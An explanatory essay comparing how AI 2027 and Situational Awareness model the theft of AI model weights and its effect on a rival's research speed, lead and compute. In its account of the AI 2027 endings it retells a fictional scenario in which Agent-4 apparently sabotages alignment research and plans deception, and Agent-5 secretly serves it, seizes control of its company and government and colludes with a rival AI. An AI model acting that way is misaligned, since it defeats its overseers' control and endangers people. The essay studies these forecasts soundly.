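# Stolen AI model weights and a rival's research speed: how much theft narrows a lead when compute is scarce

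## What model weights are and how the forecasts measure AI research speed

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own chips without repeating the training. In some forecasts of rapid AI progress, a rival, usually China, steals the weights of the leading American model and uses the model for AI research. The rival then has a model that is better at AI research than any it could have trained, but can run it only at the scale its own chips allow. A forecaster then has to estimate how fast the rival's research goes with, for example, half the leader's chips.

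*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much stealing a model's weights narrows a lead, as part of a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027, and by that August OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power ("compute") and DeepCent has 10 percent. When they published the scenario, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median dates were somewhat later. The method is of more lasting interest than the dates, and it uses a few terms that are easy to confuse.

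### Weights and algorithmic secrets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, singles out the weights for protection because producing them takes much more than using stolen ones. A developer needs a great deal of compute and training data, as well as good methods. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the compute to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training begins. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

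A project with too few chips to train a frontier model may still have enough to run one. This holds most clearly for a single copy. Running hundreds of thousands of copies takes far more chips, so the shortage limits the project again.

Weights are large, which makes them hard to steal unnoticed. In *AI 2027*, they are a file of several terabytes on a closely guarded server. OpenBrain retrains Agent-2 continually and updates its weights every day, so a stolen copy immediately begins to fall behind the original unless the thief can train it further.

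Thieves can also steal algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training or running models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can lock weights away as one digital object, whereas its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal a method.

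Such methods can save a lot of compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. If that estimate is right, a follower that obtained a full year of such methods, none of which it had found for itself, could train a given model with about a third of the compute, but it would still have to train it. The methods would also reduce the compute needed for every later training run. Weights give the follower one finished model and leave its own methods mostly unchanged, although they can also reveal some of the techniques behind them, according to the same report.

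### What an AI company does with its chips

Training is only one of the jobs that compete for a company's compute. *AI 2027* divides OpenBrain's compute in 2027 among five:

- training, which adjusts the weights of the next model;
- research experiments, mostly small training runs that test whether an idea works;
- running AI assistants, which do research work inside the company;
- data generation, in which existing models produce material for training new ones;
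- external deployment, or serving customers.

Inference means running a finished model. The third item on the list is the inference that matters most for research speed, because it determines how many AI researchers a project can run and how fast they work. Like human researchers, they also need chips for experiments to test their ideas.

In June 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain spends 6 percent of its compute on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3, the successor to Agent-2, and 25 percent on their experiments. A follower with half of OpenBrain's compute, divided in the same way, would have half as many copies of the same model and half the chips for their experiments. It could run more copies or more experiments, but only by taking chips from another use, such as training.

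*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, describes how this looks in an ordinary month. One large training run uses most of the compute. Research teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, plus even smaller runs to find bugs. The teams try ideas at the smallest scale first and move only those that work up towards the main run. AI labour speeds up writing and checking code far more than it speeds up the runs themselves.

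### The AI R&D progress multiplier

The forecasters use an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up AI research and development (R&D). In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, which means that one week of research with AI help yields as much progress as 1.5 weeks without it.

*Takeoff Forecast* formally defines the multiplier by comparing two imagined copies of the same project. The first uses its AI systems freely. The second cannot use AI to speed up its algorithmic research, but it can still experiment on models and generate training data with them, as human researchers already do. Neither can add much compute. If the second project needs five weeks to match one week of the first project's progress, the multiplier is 5.

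The multiplier counts the whole research process, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so it is far lower than the speed-up of any single task. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and more cheaply. They assume it writes code about a hundred times faster, but give it a multiplier of only 5 because people must still wait for results, discuss them and decide what to try next. To estimate the multiplier, they multiplied several guessed factors, such as less wasted compute and smaller experiments. This gave 5.8, with a 90 percent range of 3.4 to 10, and they settled on a slightly lower figure that they call "just a guess". No such system existed when they wrote, so nobody had measured its effect.

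The multiplier also covers only algorithmic progress. The authors attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to growth in compute. AI researchers speed up the first half, while chip deliveries continue at their usual pace. A multiplier of *m* therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of about (*m* + 1)/2. For 10x algorithmic progress this gives 5.5x, which the authors round down to about 5x.

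| Date in *AI 2027* | OpenBrain's multiplier | Overall speed-up by the half-and-half rule |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 |

Stolen weights can raise a follower's multiplier, but they don't directly increase its supply of chips, so the part of its progress that comes from adding compute continues as before.

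### Why 10x and 25x do not compare two projects

A multiplier gives the pace of research relative to humans who face the same problems. *AI 2027* warns against reading it as an absolute speed, since those problems may be getting harder, and gives an example. Suppose that human researchers have been halving the cost of training a certain model every year, and that AI then raises the multiplier to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days, but not for long. If humans would have reached physical limits after five to ten more years of work, the AI system reaches them after 18 to 37 days.

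Two projects may also differ in how fast they would go without AI help, so comparing their multipliers isn't enough. The race depends on research speed, which is a project's absolute rate of algorithmic progress and equals its speed without AI help times its multiplier. In August 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenBrain's speed without AI is 1 and DeepCent's is 0.7 because it has fewer chips. Their research speeds are then 25 and 7, so DeepCent moves at 28 percent of OpenBrain's pace, rather than the 40 percent given by the ratio of their multipliers.

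The technical definition in *Takeoff Forecast* differs from this plain reading. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure every company against the same hypothetical baseline of OpenBrain's human staff and compute, both growing on their past trends. They chose this because, if each company's own staff were the baseline, dismissing obsolete researchers would raise a company's multiplier sharply even though its AI had not changed, and a sudden delivery of chips would distort the figure too. They call their approach the "least bad solution" and say they are unsure about it. Under this convention, DeepCent's 10x means roughly what DeepCent's AI could do with OpenBrain's resources. It is close to a measure of the AI's quality, and the effect of having fewer chips has to be accounted for separately.

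The scenario's figures for that month do not fit together neatly on either reading. The scenario has DeepCent moving at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". But 10 divided by 25 is 0.4, even before accounting for DeepCent's shortage of chips. To reach half the pace, DeepCent would have to be a quarter faster than OpenBrain without AI, which is hard to believe of a project with half the compute. Probably the figures are rough and do not all measure the same thing, so it would be a mistake to derive one from another.

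### Two ways to count a lead

People usually state a lead in months, but once AI speeds up research, they can measure it in two ways. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The progress gap is how many months humans without AI help would need to make the same progress.

Suppose the leader has worked at a multiplier of 10 for the past two months, meaning ten times as fast as its human staff would alone, and the follower is now where the leader was two months ago. The calendar lag is two months, but the progress gap is 20 months of work at the human staff's speed. A follower working at 5 times that speed needs four months to reach the leader's current position, and the leader will have advanced further by then.

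Without AI help the two counts are equal. As multipliers rise they diverge, and they can even move in opposite directions. If the lag shrinks from six months to two while the leader goes from 1x to 10x, the gap grows from six months of human research to twenty.

Outsiders have trouble observing even the calendar lag. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they think the true lag was longer, because OpenAI probably had a model comparable to R1 in-house a few months before it released o1. Release dates become a worse measure of the lag the more a leader keeps its best models for internal research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

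### What a theft separates

A project's chips normally limit both how capable its AI researchers are and how much work they can do. A project with less compute trains weaker models and has fewer chips for running them and testing their ideas. These limits compound over time. By mid-2026 in *AI 2027*, China is falling behind on algorithms because its models are weaker, and weaker algorithms in turn lead to weaker models.

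A follower that steals the leader's model weights gets AI helpers as good as the leader's were on the day of the theft, even if its own compute could not have trained models that good. The follower's chips still limit how many helpers can work at once and how many experiments they can run.

In a small early case from the scenario, Agent-1, the model before Agent-2, makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, and the scenario estimates that China could raise its own research speed by "nearly 50%" if it stole the weights. For the gain to be that large, China's own models must be contributing almost nothing. If they already gave a multiplier of 1.2, replacing them with a model that gives 1.5 would add only 25 percent. China must also have enough chips to give its researchers about as much help from Agent-1 as OpenBrain's researchers get. That takes relatively few chips while AI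 systems assist a human staff of limited size. It takes many more when the AI systems are the staff, as at OpenBrain in 2027, because the size of the workforce then depends on how many copies a project can run.

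## How AI 2027 tells the theft of Agent-2

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation that Daniel Kokotajlo runs, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo, who had earlier worked on governance at OpenAI, developed the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts as a story. The year in the title was their most likely date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), not their median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland put the median at 2030 for Kokotajlo and 2035 for himself, and added that recent progress might already have brought both dates forward.

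Lifland also explained that on the largest matters, such as timing and the role of governments, AI 2027 describes what its authors thought most likely. They filled in many details that they knew were individually unlikely, because a concrete story needs them. They also thought that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than written. The theft is a single event in the story, but the size of America's lead depends on it from then on.

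### The multipliers on both sides

Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), the scenario's supplement on security, lists the AI R&D progress multipliers of OpenBrain and DeepCent at six dates. The last column below is calculated from those figures. It subtracts 1 from each multiplier, which leaves what AI adds to human research, and gives DeepCent's result as a share of OpenBrain's.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent's gain from AI as a share of OpenBrain's |
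|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 40% |
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 50% |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 75% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 38% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and DeepCent's research speed multiplier rises from 1.5 in December 2026 to 4 in April. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, since OpenBrain's multiplier also rose from 2 to 5. Dean puts China about six months behind until the theft. With the same lag in April, DeepCent would have matched OpenBrain's multiplier from the previous October, which was a little under 2. On that estimate, the theft roughly doubled DeepCent's multiplier.

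DeepCent gains on OpenBrain only briefly. Before the theft, DeepCent gets half as much out of AI as OpenBrain does. Two months after it, DeepCent gets three quarters as much, but by August it gets less than half. DeepCent's multiplier is still growing quickly then, but OpenBrain's is growing much faster.

These figures deserve less trust than their precision suggests. Dean uses them to project how good each side's AI becomes at hacking, and gives no derivation for DeepCent's. They already account for the damage from each side's sabotage of the other, and they are based on the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

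### Stealing Agent-1 or waiting for a better model

AI 2027 says that China could increase its research speed by "nearly 50%" if it stole Agent-1 in early 2026. On Dean's figures, the gain would be about 30 percent, because DeepCent's own models already speed up its research by a factor of 1.15 in December 2025.

China does not try at that point. By the middle of the year its leaders have committed to the race, and they start to merge the country's AI companies into a collective under DeepCent. China then has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, equal to 3 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), twice what it had a year earlier. *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to the scenario, attributes the growth to smuggled Nvidia chips worth 450,000 H100e, Huawei's domestic chips worth 800,000, and legal imports worth 250,000. The DeepCent collective uses almost half of the national total.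 The rest runs services such as social network recommendations, or sits in clusters too small and scattered to be useful.

In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence agencies constantly steal algorithmic secrets from American companies. Stealing the weights would take a much larger operation, and the agencies think they could do it perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leadership therefore has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain's security will by then be too strong for China to breach.

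The scenario doesn't take the debate further, but Dean's figures allow a rough estimate of what China gains by waiting for Agent-2. Suppose that China had stolen Agent-1 in June 2026 and that it had multiplied DeepCent's research speed by a steady 1.5. DeepCent's own models would have given a multiplier of about 1.3 at that time, if their multiplier grew evenly over the year, and would have reached 1.5 by December. Over those six months, the theft would have gained DeepCent about two weeks of research at the pace of humans working without AI. Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace at the start of 2027. If it did the same for DeepCent, whose own models then gave 1.5, DeepCent would gain the same two weeks of research in about ten days.

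The estimate may understate the gain from stealing Agent-1 early, because DeepCent could have improved its copy. OpenBrain improved the original, and by January 2027 the latest version doubles OpenBrain's research pace. If DeepCent had kept up with those improvements, it would have gained about two and a half months of research by December. A stolen Agent-2 would still provide the same gain in seven weeks.

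Waiting also gives DeepCent more chips to run a stolen model on. In mid-2026 China begins to build a huge datacentre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends over 80 percent of its new AI chips there. By February 2027 the site has the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips. A model stolen in the summer of 2026 would have run on a much smaller and more scattered supply.

A thief who gets only one attempt therefore does better to wait while models are improving this fast, as long as the opportunity lasts. AI 2027 assumes that it does, and gives no probability that OpenBrain's security would have become too strong for China's spies by the following February. If that probability were high enough, the same calculation would favour stealing Agent-1.

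### What China takes in February 2027

In AI 2027, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but it is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists in "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. OpenBrain keeps it for internal research, where each human researcher now manages a team of AI systems. Only 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 officials are supposed to know what it can do, but several Chinese spies are among those with access. OpenBrain presents the model to the US government in February, and China's leaders order its theft.

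The spies and hackers steal one snapshot of the weights, a file of about three terabytes. China already has much of what it needs alongside the weights, because its intelligence services have followed OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years and occasionally stolen code. The theft adds a trained model to that knowledge, and having both probably helps explain how DeepCent can go on to train the model further.

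Russia attempts the same theft and fails. Its spies also regularly steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these are of little use because Russia has no notable AGI project. The weights would presumably have been of limited use too, since Russia would have needed chips and researchers to speed up research with them.

OpenBrain discovers the theft the same morning, when a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic flags an unusual transfer. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

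The stolen model, Agent-2, remains OpenBrain's best for only about a month after the theft. In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs, which lead to Agent-3. One lets a model carry its reasoning forward without writing it out as text, and the other is a more efficient way for a model to learn from its own best work. The stolen weights include neither advance, although a spy inside OpenBrain continues to pass algorithmic secrets to Beijing.

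### Getting the stolen model to run

At the time of the theft, OpenBrain has about twice DeepCent's compute, and the other American companies together have five times DeepCent's. DeepCent's hardware puts it at a greater disadvantage than the two-to-one ratio suggests. Its chips are worse on average, so it needs more of them for the same computing power, and they come from different makers, which makes them hard to connect efficiently. Many cannot run CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI code relies on. DeepCent's training code is therefore more complicated, slower and more likely to fail.

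Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that using chips efficiently mostly takes effort and testing, which Agent-2 does well. DeepCent puts the stolen model to work on its own datacentres, and "within a month or so" it uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs. After that, its main handicap is having less computing power.

This assumption is convenient for the story, and a month may be optimistic. DeepCent needs Agent-2 to fix the systems that Agent-2 runs on, so the first weeks should be the slowest. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 4 in March to 10 in June, so if DeepCent spent those three months on repairs, OpenBrain would be working more than twice as fast as in March by the time the repairs were done.

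The stolen file alone also doesn't easily explain the multiplier of 4 that Dean gives DeepCent for April. In January, Agent-2 gave OpenBrain a multiplier of 3 with twice the compute. OpenBrain needed Agent-3 to reach 4 in March, yet DeepCent matches that a month later with an older model and half the chips. DeepCent may have used leaked methods to improve Agent-2 very quickly. Or the figure may describe what DeepCent's AI could do with OpenBrain's resources, in line with the formal definition of the multiplier, though even then Agent-2 must have improved since January. If neither explanation is right, the increase in DeepCent's multiplier after the theft is somewhat too large.

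### Half the pace, two months behind

By August 2027 DeepCent has tested, deployed and post-trained Agent-2 (trained the finished model further to improve particular skills). DeepCent still progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, but it is now two months behind, down from about six before the theft.

*AI 2027* compares OpenBrain's 20 percent of the world's AI compute in that month with China's whole share, 10 percent, but DeepCent has only part of China's compute. According to the notes, 60 percent of China's compute (5 million H100e) is at the Tianwan site, and DeepCent uses another 15 percent elsewhere for less important work. DeepCent therefore has about 7.5 percent of the world's compute, so OpenBrain's advantage is closer to 2.7 to 1 than to 2 to 1, or 3.3 to 1 if only the Tianwan site counts. OpenBrain also uses part of its compute to serve customers, so none of these ratios compares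 research compute alone.

China's stock of chips has grown from 3 million H100e to about 8 million since mid-2026, but its share of the world total has fallen from 12 to 10 percent. DeepCent's compute has grown faster than China's as a whole because almost all new Chinese chips now go to Tianwan.

In AI 2027, a single theft moves DeepCent ahead of all of OpenBrain's American rivals, at least judging by what they have released. In July these companies release AI systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January, which puts them roughly six months behind. Together they hold about half of the world's compute, five times China's share. The comparison is loose, because each company has only part of that compute and may have better models in-house. Without the theft, DeepCent would presumably have been among them or further back.

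In August, American investigators catch China's last spy in OpenBrain, but Beijing has already learned what Agent-3 can do, how it works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. The United States also tightens its chip export controls again. DeepCent will have to train its own models from now on, with fewer chips, and AI 2027 predicts that the company will fall further behind.

China's leaders consider how to respond. The doves suggest trying again to steal the weights, perhaps by getting people into a datacentre. The hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC still produces more than 80 percent of America's AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. Action against Taiwan is aimed at the compute gap and the treaty at the race itself, neither of which the theft had changed.

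### How the lag decides the vote on Agent-4

In September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and raises the multiplier to 50. Researchers find signs that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment research, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Tools that read its internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, return to Agent-3 and build a more transparent successor.

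OpenBrain's leaders find the evidence circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind, so China might take the lead if OpenBrain stops. In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee hears the same argument against stopping. It could slow the work without giving up the lead if the United States first crippled DeepCent, probably by bombing its datacentres, or reached a last-minute treaty with China, but both seem far-fetched.

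Lifland says in his AXRP interview that the committee faces this dilemma because stealing the weights kept China close behind. With a six-month lead, the committee could have paused for a good while and stayed ahead. Even the two-month lead may allow a pause of more than two months, because DeepCent has fewer chips for repeating OpenBrain's work. No one on the committee makes that point, and its members treat the two months as all the time they have.

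The story splits when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6 to 4 to do so. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader, who now fears both defeat and misaligned AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", although a month earlier the argument against a pause was that the lead was too short. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-5, secretly serves Agent-4's aims and gains control of the company and then of much of the government. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned. The two systems negotiate a sham peace between their countries and design a joint successor, which kills nearly all humans in 2030.

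In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops relying on Agent-4 and uses its lead to work on safety. It builds a new model, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Safer-1 starts from Agent-2's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenBrain thus returns to the generation of model that China has already stolen, so its advantage has to come from compute. The other American companies hand over their datacentres in exchange for a role in the merged company, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to about 50 percent. The United States has 70 percent in total, but the rest is too scattered or needed for critical work.

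This ending is better: American AI is aligned, and there is a deal with China, whose AI is not. Lifland stresses how narrowly this happens. OpenBrain has only a few months to test its new methods and is never sure that they work. Lifland and his co-authors tried to write a version that would still end well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but could not find one that seemed realistic. In both endings, then, the theft does its greatest harm by taking away time that OpenBrain could have spent on safety, rather than by bringing DeepCent closer to winning.

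### What the authors have revised

Lifland's account in the AXRP interview follows the original closely. China steals the weights because OpenBrain is close to automating all of its coding, and the theft tightens a race in which China had been well behind. In the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in 2026, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* describes itself as a recommendation rather than a prediction, so it cannot serve as a new estimate of what a thief would gain.

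The revisions Lifland describes concern the assumptions around the theft. One corrects a mistake in the model used to forecast when coding would be automated. In the original model, if AI doubled the speed of research, progress ran twice as fast as before. But research gets harder as the easier discoveries run out, so doubling the research effort less than doubles progress. In the corrected model, AI help brings automated coding forward by much less. Agent-1 and Agent-2 both belong to the period before coding is automated, so stolen copies would not take DeepCent as far in a few months as they do in the story. The correction also slows OpenBrain, so it probably stretches the episode out more than it changes who gains from it.

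Lifland also expects slower progress after that point. In the scenario, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. His median for a similar stretch, starting from a somewhat weaker coding system, is now two years, and he thinks it could take ten or more. At that pace, models two months apart would be much closer in ability than in the scenario, and the committee would have less reason to fear a short pause.

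AI 2027's assumption that a single company leads has held up worst. When writing began in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, mostly because it had started using large amounts of compute sooner. By publication the race looked closer, but changing the plot would have meant rewriting most of it. Lifland now thinks a close race between several companies is more likely, and says he and his coauthors could have foreseen it from the way compute was spreading.

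A close race between AI companies would affect the theft in ways that the scenario does not explore. A thief could choose among several companies and would need to get into only one. If the leading company had less than 20 percent of the world's compute, a Chinese project that had gathered most of its country's chips in one place would face a smaller compute gap than DeepCent does. But a close race would leave less of a secret lead to steal. OpenBrain can keep Agent-2 to itself because no competitor is close behind, and Lifland expects companies that compete closely to release models sooner after building them.

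## How Situational Awareness treats the theft of an automated researcher

In June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027* came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays in which he predicts artificial general intelligence by about 2027. He had worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. In the essay *Lock Down the Labs*, he writes that if China stole a model that could do the work of AI researchers, "any lead the US had would vanish". This is a stronger claim than the one in *AI 2027*, where DeepCent is still two months behind after its theft.

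The two accounts differ mainly over chips. In *AI 2027*, China's smaller share of the world's compute slows it down. Aschenbrenner never says how many chips the thief would have, but he argues that China could eventually build more computing power than the United States, which would make any shortage temporary.

### From a copied file to a lost lead

A finished model is a file, so anyone who copies it gets the product of years of work and enormous spending. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison leaves out that the amount of research a copied model can do depends on the chips that run it, whereas a duplicate bomb is as powerful as the original.

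*Situational Awareness* warns about the theft of an automated AI researcher, a model that reads the literature, thinks of new ideas, writes the code for experiments and interprets the results. It argues that China could use a stolen copy at once, even if it had been far behind, because it would hardly need good researchers of its own. China could then start its own "intelligence explosion", in which AI researchers develop better AI researchers. Another essay in the series, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, estimates that this would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. It puts the usual pace at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold, so a decade's progress would make the same chips about 100,000 times as effective.

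The theft would also leave the United States less time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to delay for perhaps six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure the new systems are safe. If China is going through the explosion at the same time, he expects both countries to rush, because even a few months' lead in superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage. He therefore thinks the theft would be extremely dangerous even if the United States still finished slightly ahead.

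How much a theft helps the thief depends heavily on when it happens. Situational Awareness says stealing GPT-4 would do little for China without the recipe for making it. GPT-4 could not do research, so a thief would still have needed to know how to train a better model. An automated researcher could presumably work out the recipe.

His timetable in *From AGI to Superintelligence* makes the change more gradual than that contrast suggests. If the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate, he expects AI to speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, by more than 3 times in 2027–28 and by at least 10 times in 2028–29. In the middle stage, AI does over 90 percent of the work and people do the rest. Stealing a model at that stage would be much like stealing Agent-2, which triples OpenBrain's pace under human managers. The theft he fears most would come slightly later, in about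 2028. He thinks it takes years to build security that would stop a state from stealing a model, so he wants companies to start well before 2028.

### How much of the lead goes

Aschenbrenner gives more than one estimate of the lead that would remain after a theft. In his passage on the automated researcher, he says the lead would vanish. Later in the same essay, he says the United States might stay just ahead, and contrasts a lead of one to two years with one of one to two months. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his essay on competition with China, he contrasts two years with two months, and adds that China could even overtake the United States if it took fewer precautions.

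If these figures describe the lead before and after theft, the United States loses more than 90 percent of it. In *AI 2027* it loses two thirds, going from six months to two. But Aschenbrenner doesn't derive his figures, and they cover leaked secrets as well as stolen weights, so it is safer to treat them as illustrations. Both scenarios leave the United States a month or two ahead, so the larger percentage loss in *Situational Awareness* comes mostly from a larger starting lead.

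If algorithms improved by five orders of magnitude a year during an intelligence explosion, the leader's would become nearly seven times as efficient in two months. This explains how Situational Awareness can claim both that a lead of a few months might decide a war and that two months would leave no margin for safety. AI systems would do a lot of research in that time, but people would have hardly any time to check it.

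China could erase the lead permanently only if it improved its copy as fast as the United States improved the original, and that depends partly on chips.

### What a shortage of chips would cost the thief

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner calculates the number of AI researchers from the number of chips. He assumes tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, costing about $1 an hour each. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that output equals about 200 million people thinking. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of 100 million people.

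Situational Awareness doesn't estimate how many automated researchers a country could run with stolen weights. Its own figure of about 100 million is proportional to the number of chips, so a country with a tenth as many chips could run about 10 million. On the essay's assumptions, the smaller number would hardly slow that country's research. A leading AI company had only a few hundred researchers when the essay came out, and the essay predicts that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress about tenfold. If extra researchers add so little, having nine tenths fewer of them would make little difference.

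Aschenbrenner thinks the compute available for experiments is probably the most important limit on an intelligence explosion. He still expects research to speed up tenfold, because he thinks automated researchers would get at least ten times as much out of the same chips. They could test ideas at small scale, check their code thoroughly before running it and learn to predict the results of many experiments. People at AI companies agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

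But both sides could make these savings, and the savings multiply whatever compute a project already has. If the thief has a third of the leader's experiment compute and each side gets ten times as much out of its chips, the thief still has a third as much to work with. The argument is a good reason to think a thief could start an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that the thief could keep up with the leader.

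How far the thief would fall behind depends on how much experiment compute affects research speed. Aschenbrenner reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asks why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to frontier progress when perhaps a thousand people inside AI companies do most of it. Bradbury attributes this to academics' lack of compute. If he is right, many of the stolen AI researchers would be idle for lack of chips.

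Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand academics are of comparable quality, and that most of them haven't worked on language models and don't know what the companies know. He adds that Google DeepMind is rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI but doesn't seem to be making much faster algorithmic progress. If the rumour is true, a thief with half the leader's compute might do research at well over half the leader's speed. Neither comparison is strong evidence, since the groups differ in much more than compute.

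*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, the essay on datacentres in *Situational Awareness*, gives compute more weight. It says that having the most compute will probably still matter a lot after artificial general intelligence arrives. That is hard to reconcile with a theft wiping out the whole lead, unless China has about as much compute as the United States.

### What algorithmic secrets are worth in compute

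For the years just after 2024, Aschenbrenner worried more about the theft of algorithmic secrets than the theft of weights. He estimated that stolen secrets would help China as much as making its training cluster (a group of chips that train one model together) 10 to 100 times as large. The range fits his trend of algorithms improving by half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, American companies that kept their methods secret would gain a tenfold advantage in two years and a hundredfold advantage in four, if Chinese researchers found none of the methods themselves.

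Situational Awareness predicted that the leading companies' advantage would grow because they had stopped publishing their advances and were running out of internet text to train on. It expected that more compute alone would soon stop producing better models, and that companies would find methods to get past this limit within one or two years. A rival without those methods would be stuck, however many chips it had.

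Aschenbrenner rejects the objection that stolen methods are of little use without the practical experience behind them. He argues that Chinese companies already know how to manage large training runs, and that someone could explain the secret methods in a one-hour call. This is plausible for a single change to a model's design, but less obviously true of a whole research programme, with its data, tools and record of failed experiments.

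Even a complete theft of secrets does not change how many chips each country has. Suppose the United States has three times as much compute as China, and its methods get ten times as much out of each chip, for a total advantage of thirtyfold. If China steals all the methods, the advantage falls to threefold. That is a huge gain for China, but to close the rest of the gap it needs more chips, or methods that are better than the American ones.

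### Whether China could build its way out

Aschenbrenner thinks China may well get the chips. By 2024 it could manufacture 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B performed about as well as an A100 and cost around $17,000. Nvidia's H100 was perhaps three times as powerful and cost $20,000 to $25,000, so China paid two to three times as much for the same performance. He considers this affordable, since chips make up only 50 to 60 percent of a datacentre's cost. He admits that nobody knew how many such chips China could produce, and that they still relied on Western memory.

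Aschenbrenner also expects the largest clusters to run short of electricity before chips. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he projects that the largest cluster will need about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 gigawatts in 2030. The 2030 figure is more than a fifth of American electricity production. In the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity had barely grown, so he thinks China could build more new capacity than the United States.

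The reasoning in Situational Awareness suits a country that can buy as many chips as it can power. Situational Awareness calculates that the world's 2024 output of AI chips would almost have filled the cluster it projects for 2028. But American export controls keep China from buying many of those chips, so it could have plenty of electricity and too few chips to use it.

Aschenbrenner's dates cause another difficulty. He thinks artificial general intelligence will probably need a cluster that costs $100 billion or less, which he expects by about 2028. China's advantage in construction would matter most for the 100-gigawatt cluster, which he expects in 2030. If China stole an automated researcher in 2028 and the intelligence explosion took a year, most of it would be over by 2030, and China would have to get through it with the chips it already had or had on order. Even a limit on compute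 that lasted only three years would outlast the race he describes.

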